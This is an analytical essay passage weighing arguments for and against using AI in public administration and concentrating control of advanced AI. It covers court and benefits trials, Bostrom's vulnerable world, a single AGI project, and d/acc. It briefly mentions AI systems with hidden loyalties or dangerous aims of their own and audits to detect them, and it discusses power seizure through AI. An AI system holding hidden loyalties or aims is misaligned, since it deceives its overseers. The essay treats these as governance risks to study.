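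Even a large majority in a survey would not amount to consent. Most respondents have never lived under the system they are asked about, and those who approve can't consent on behalf of those who said no. People may also approve of a system because they know little about it, as with the Chinese students whose support for social credit fell once they learned how the state could use it.

People who use an AI system to get a permit haven't consented to being governed by it if there is no other way to get one. David Hume made this point about governments in 1748. He compared a poor man who stays in his country to someone carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A local referendum on using an AI administrator would come closer to consent if voters knew who owned the system and how often it was wrong, and if the city could hold another vote later and act on the result.

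## Arguments for concentrated control

Some people would welcome much of what the critics fear. Some think AI should make more of the decisions that officials make now, and others think only a few actors should control powerful AI. These claims are separate, and an argument for one may not support the other. If a city let an open-weight model on its own computers decide every parking appeal, no company would gain power over the city. A single company could also own all the advanced AI in a country where officials still decided every case.

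Supporters of using more AI in administration cite speed and accuracy, while supporters of having only a few organizations control AI cite safety, rivalry with China and the cost of the best models.

### Better administration

Public services are often slow and wrong, which also harms people. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites 2017 figures showing that injured American veterans waited five to seven years for appeals over disability benefits, and that an estimated 7 per cent died waiting. If AI can shorten such delays without causing more mistakes, governments have a strong reason to use it. In the Berggruen Institute's essay, Jamie Susskind writes that he would rather get his benefits on time from a faceless system than late from a friendly but incompetent official.

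The largest trial so far took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected to about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 got the assistant and six lectures on using it, 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

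Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts with many trained users to districts with few. In a district with the median share of trained users (about 20 per cent of judges), the courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 per cent of the average. Appeals per thousand cases fell very slightly, so the judges do not seem to have become careless.

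The gain may be real, but the figure looks high. If it came entirely from the fifth of judges who were trained, each must have resolved about 30 per cent more cases, yet they sent the assistant only about five prompts a week. The estimate also uses only one year of court records after the training.

Smaller studies have mixed results. Courts give default judgments when a defendant does not respond, and someone has to check that the claimant's papers are in order. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant made reviewers 6 per cent more accurate and cut their time by over 25 per cent. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues tested a tool that drafts questions for people claiming unemployment benefit and for their former employers. It did much better than the agency's past records, and staff liked it. But in a randomised trial, staff who used it worked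 no faster or better than those without it, though their work may have been more consistent.

The Colorado result is a reason to distrust before-and-after comparisons. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports that a Brazilian government office cut its average processing time from 17.9 days to 14.7 in the year it adopted AI. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the reduction the AI caused.

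Someone might go further and argue that AI should decide alone, because people often ignore its good advice. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles difficult questions about food benefits. Those without help got 49 per cent right, while those who saw suggestions that were at least 96 per cent accurate got 76 per cent. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got 35 per cent of the hardest questions wrong, because they often didn't follow the suggestions. However, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy on easy questions by two thirds, and a real chatbot built for such caseworkers got 15 per cent of the questions wrong. The researchers also asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, which an office would normally allow.

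AI can apply some legal rules more reliably than judges do. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a made-up dispute over a car accident that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 made no legal errors, regardless of which side was made to seem more sympathetic, while the judges made some. It is less clear that this makes it a better judge. *Judge AI* (2026) found that a model followed the law about as strictly as a group of students did, and few people would want students as judges. A judge who departs from a rule may have made a mistake, or may have seen that applying the rule would be unjust.

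The promise of less corruption has the least evidence, because Albania's Diella had not awarded any contracts by late 2026. Speed can also do harm. A system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect benefit fraud falsely accused more than 20,000 people. Ho, Martin and colleagues warn against hasty technological fixes and mention a state agency's claim that its AI had "taught itself" all the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month.

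None of these gains requires a few actors to control AI. The Colorado tool used open-weight models inside the agency's own computing system because claimants' data had to stay there. JudgeGPT depended on OpenAI, but IPRI (2025), a Pakistani policy institute, recommends that the courts run open-source software on local servers and that an independent board approve and monitor their AI. Trials like these can justify giving AI more work in a particular office, but not letting one company supply every office.

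### The vulnerable world

Safety is a better reason for having few controllers. The argument has three premises:

1. Some technology will let one reckless or malicious actor cause a catastrophe.
2. If enough people have access to it, someone will.
3. Only limiting access, or closely watching everyone who has it, can reliably prevent this.

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is an invention that would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

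Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that physicists had instead discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people today, each able to destroy a city.

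Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

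Leaving this condition would take much stronger policing, much stronger global governance, or both. Policing could stop an individual with a home-made bomb, but only a global authority could restrain states that each gain by striking first. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that, at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

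The first two premises have some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Its sarin attack on the city's underground in 1995 killed 13 people. Lack of skill limited the cult more than lack of motivation did, and AI might give similar groups that skill.

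Bostrom gives no verdict on whether the protection universal surveillance offers is worth its dangers, though people often read him as recommending it. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the hypothesis, points out that Bostrom calls such surveillance necessary only for particular kinds of black ball. Bostrom himself warns that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, that people might stop saying anything unconventional, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

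The third premise is the weakest, because a government can often control one dangerous step instead of watching everybody. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. This would concentrate control over a single service, and a company that abused it would not rule anyone. Nuclear weapons that could be made from glass and metal would be harder to contain, because nobody could control the supply of such common materials.

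### One state-led project or several

The same reasoning can suggest that the world should have as few developers of advanced AI as possible. In *IV. The Project*, part of the influential 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence. He compared leaving the task to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He suggested that the leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the state as Boeing does, without being literally nationalised.

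Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He also thought competition would push them to neglect safety, whereas a single project could use some of its lead to slow down. Above all, he wanted a proper chain of command. He argued that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed the first time they were tested.

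But a project that built loyal military AI could make the generals' refusals irrelevant, and so destroy a check that Aschenbrenner relies on.

He has a financial interest in the subject because he launched an AI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. But others share his view. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a US congressional commission has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the mental work people do. It also says Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company.

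The original Manhattan Project suggests that a secret state project may not be secure. Soviet spies worked inside it and helped their country test a bomb in 1949. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing, and notes that the software around a model has been cheap and easy to build. Advanced chips are much harder to make, but a government can restrict their export without merging the companies that use them.

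In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could reduce it too. Competition can improve safety, because rivals look for faults in one another's systems. The effect on racing with China is unclear. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause, but it might also prompt China to centralise its own effort or blockade Taiwan.

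The effect on security is similarly uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help but would also be a more tempting target. It would more clearly concentrate power, since no competitor would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing or a reason to offer the public better access, and the project would be closer to the president. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall balance very unclear, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power. They say they would change their minds if, for example, only a single project could keep models secure.

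The merger Aschenbrenner predicted could still happen within his timeframe. As of early December 2026, however, the companies remained separate, and the government had spent much of the year in court against one of them.

### Staying ahead of China

Another argument is that the country with the best AI may gain a decisive military advantage, and that a democracy is less likely than a one-party state to abuse it. On this view, staying ahead takes enormous data centres, so democracies should support their largest companies instead of breaking them up.

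The first two premises are reasonable, as long as the leading democracy remains a democracy. The third requires large companies, but not necessarily a monopoly. If the five leading American developers had pooled their chips at the end of 2025, the merged project would have had about 3.6 times as much computing power as the largest of them, by Epoch AI's estimates. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. A merger would therefore provide about the same increase as ten months of normal growth.

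That is a large gain, given that Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind. But the gain would happen only once, and the project would get all of it only if it stopped serving customers. The merged developer might also improve its methods more slowly without rivals.

NASA's experience suggests that a national programme can benefit from competing contractors. In 2014 it hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, and agreed to pay Boeing much more. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020. Boeing flew its first in 2024, but the capsule developed faults and its two astronauts came home with SpaceX. If NASA had chosen only Boeing, the United States would still have depended on Russia for seats.

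A defender of large companies might point to Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947 while its owner, AT&T, dominated American telephony. But in 1956 the government made the company license its existing patents for free. A 2020 study by Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the free licensing led to a lasting increase in innovation, except in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. So even a monopoly that produces great inventions can limit how others build on them.

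State support is compatible with competition. A government can fund research, speed up permits for power lines and help several companies guard against spies. American developers already lead China while competing hard with one another, which is good evidence that a country does not need a domestic monopoly to achieve scale.

### The cost of frontier AI

Frontier AI is so expensive that only very large companies, or start-ups with very rich backers, can build it. Supporters of concentrated control argue that the size of these companies is worth accepting because progress depends on it and the public gets most of the benefit.

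There is good historical evidence that innovation mainly benefits users. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. AI seems to be following this pattern, as the cost of a given level of performance is falling fast. But prices usually fall because competitors copy an invention, and a developer without competitors could keep more of the gain.

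High costs limit the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. Forethought points out that if revenue is more than double the cost of training, the market can support two developers. Suppose training a frontier model costs $10 billion and customers pay $45 billion more than it costs to serve them. Four developers splitting this equally would each get $11.25 billion, enough to cover their training costs as long as competition didn't lower prices too far. Together they would spend $40 billion on training, and society would pay $30 billion more than with a single developer in exchange for having a choice.

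If the market could support only one developer, it would be a natural monopoly, like a city's water supply. Governments usually own such monopolies or regulate their prices. High costs would then be an argument for public control over the company, not for leaving it alone.

### Misuse against abuse

Arguments about safety conflict with arguments about power. The more actors have powerful AI, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it or neglect safety to get ahead, but if only a few have it, they can more easily abuse everyone else.

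A simple model shows how the two dangers trade off. Suppose each developer has a chance m of causing a catastrophe through misuse or carelessness, and the chance that one of them seizes power is a divided by the number of developers, n, because rivals can resist. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding both is

(1 − m)^n × (1 − a/n)

The table shows the chance of disaster for invented values of m and a. m starts at 1 per cent and a at 20 per cent. Better defences then reduce m to 0.1 per cent, or strong oversight reduces a to 5 per cent.

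| Developers | As things stand | With better defences | With strong oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| 20 | 19% | 3% | 18% |

In the model, five developers are currently safer than one or twenty. Having many becomes safer as defences improve, while strong oversight reduces the risk of having few. The model leaves out a good deal, including the possibilities that closer competition could make every developer more careless and that the two disasters may not be equally bad. It also counts only developers, although anyone can download and use an open-weight AI system.

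80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could reduce other risks from AI. A sole developer would have no competitive reason to neglect safety, fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons, and war between great powers would be impossible if one country held all the power. It replies that regulation, international agreements and technical research can reduce these risks too, and that the struggle for sole control might increase them, because actors who expected to lose everything might take greater gambles. This reply is strong because the safety argument describes a world in which someone has already gained control, and barely addresses the danger of getting there.

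Efforts to prevent concentration could backfire. An 80,000 Hours profile warns that publicising how a small group might take over could give power-seekers ideas, or start a scramble in which each side tries to seize power first. Strict government oversight could stop a company's leader from seizing power but help an official do so. The profile recommends less confrontational language and work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties. These audits also help detect systems with dangerous aims of their own.

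### Few developers under many overseers

One compromise is to keep the number of developers small and divide the power to supervise them. Hadshar and Davidson describe a central project limited to initial training and safety tests. It would have to share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several developers could keep competing but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

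Both designs depend on the project or the central body obeying its rules. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power, and they had not seen a plan they considered close to strong enough. Dividing physical control of the hardware might help if the rules failed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply across democratic countries. If no country had enough chips to run the project alone, the others could stop it by withdrawing theirs. However, there would be more sites to protect against theft.

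Governments could also own a project jointly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines AGI development by a group of governments, and Forethought's podcast on the series discusses Intelsat as a model. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites as a commercial service. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with about 61 per cent. That share made the United States willing to join, but it left the other members little power to restrain it at first. A similar AI project would probably involve the same bargain, and countries outside it would have no vote.

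### Defensive and decentralised technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather make it safe for many people to have powerful technology than concentrate control of it. In *My Techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", where "d" stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. He argues that some technologies make attack easier and others defence, and that societies should speed up the defensive ones. Where defence is easy, people have less need of a powerful protector who might turn on them. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and govern itself locally.

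Buterin's defences include better air filtration and faster vaccines against engineered diseases, more secure software against hackers, and tools that help people recognise false information. Many of them protect against governments and companies as well as criminals. Encryption, for instance, makes it harder for a thief to read someone's messages and for the police to read everyone's. Oversight lacks this advantage because each new overseer could also abuse its position.

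The proposal works only if defences are ready in time. Improving the ventilation of a country's schools and offices takes years, whereas a dangerous model can spread in a day. There may also be no adequate defence against some weapons, and Bostrom suggests that nuclear bombs may be an example.

Buterin himself proposed a central control to address this problem. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that the chips in large data centres should require new signatures every week from three international bodies. Withholding the signatures in an emergency could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so nobody could use them to switch off an enemy's AI and keep their own. But all three bodies would have to sign, so any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing.
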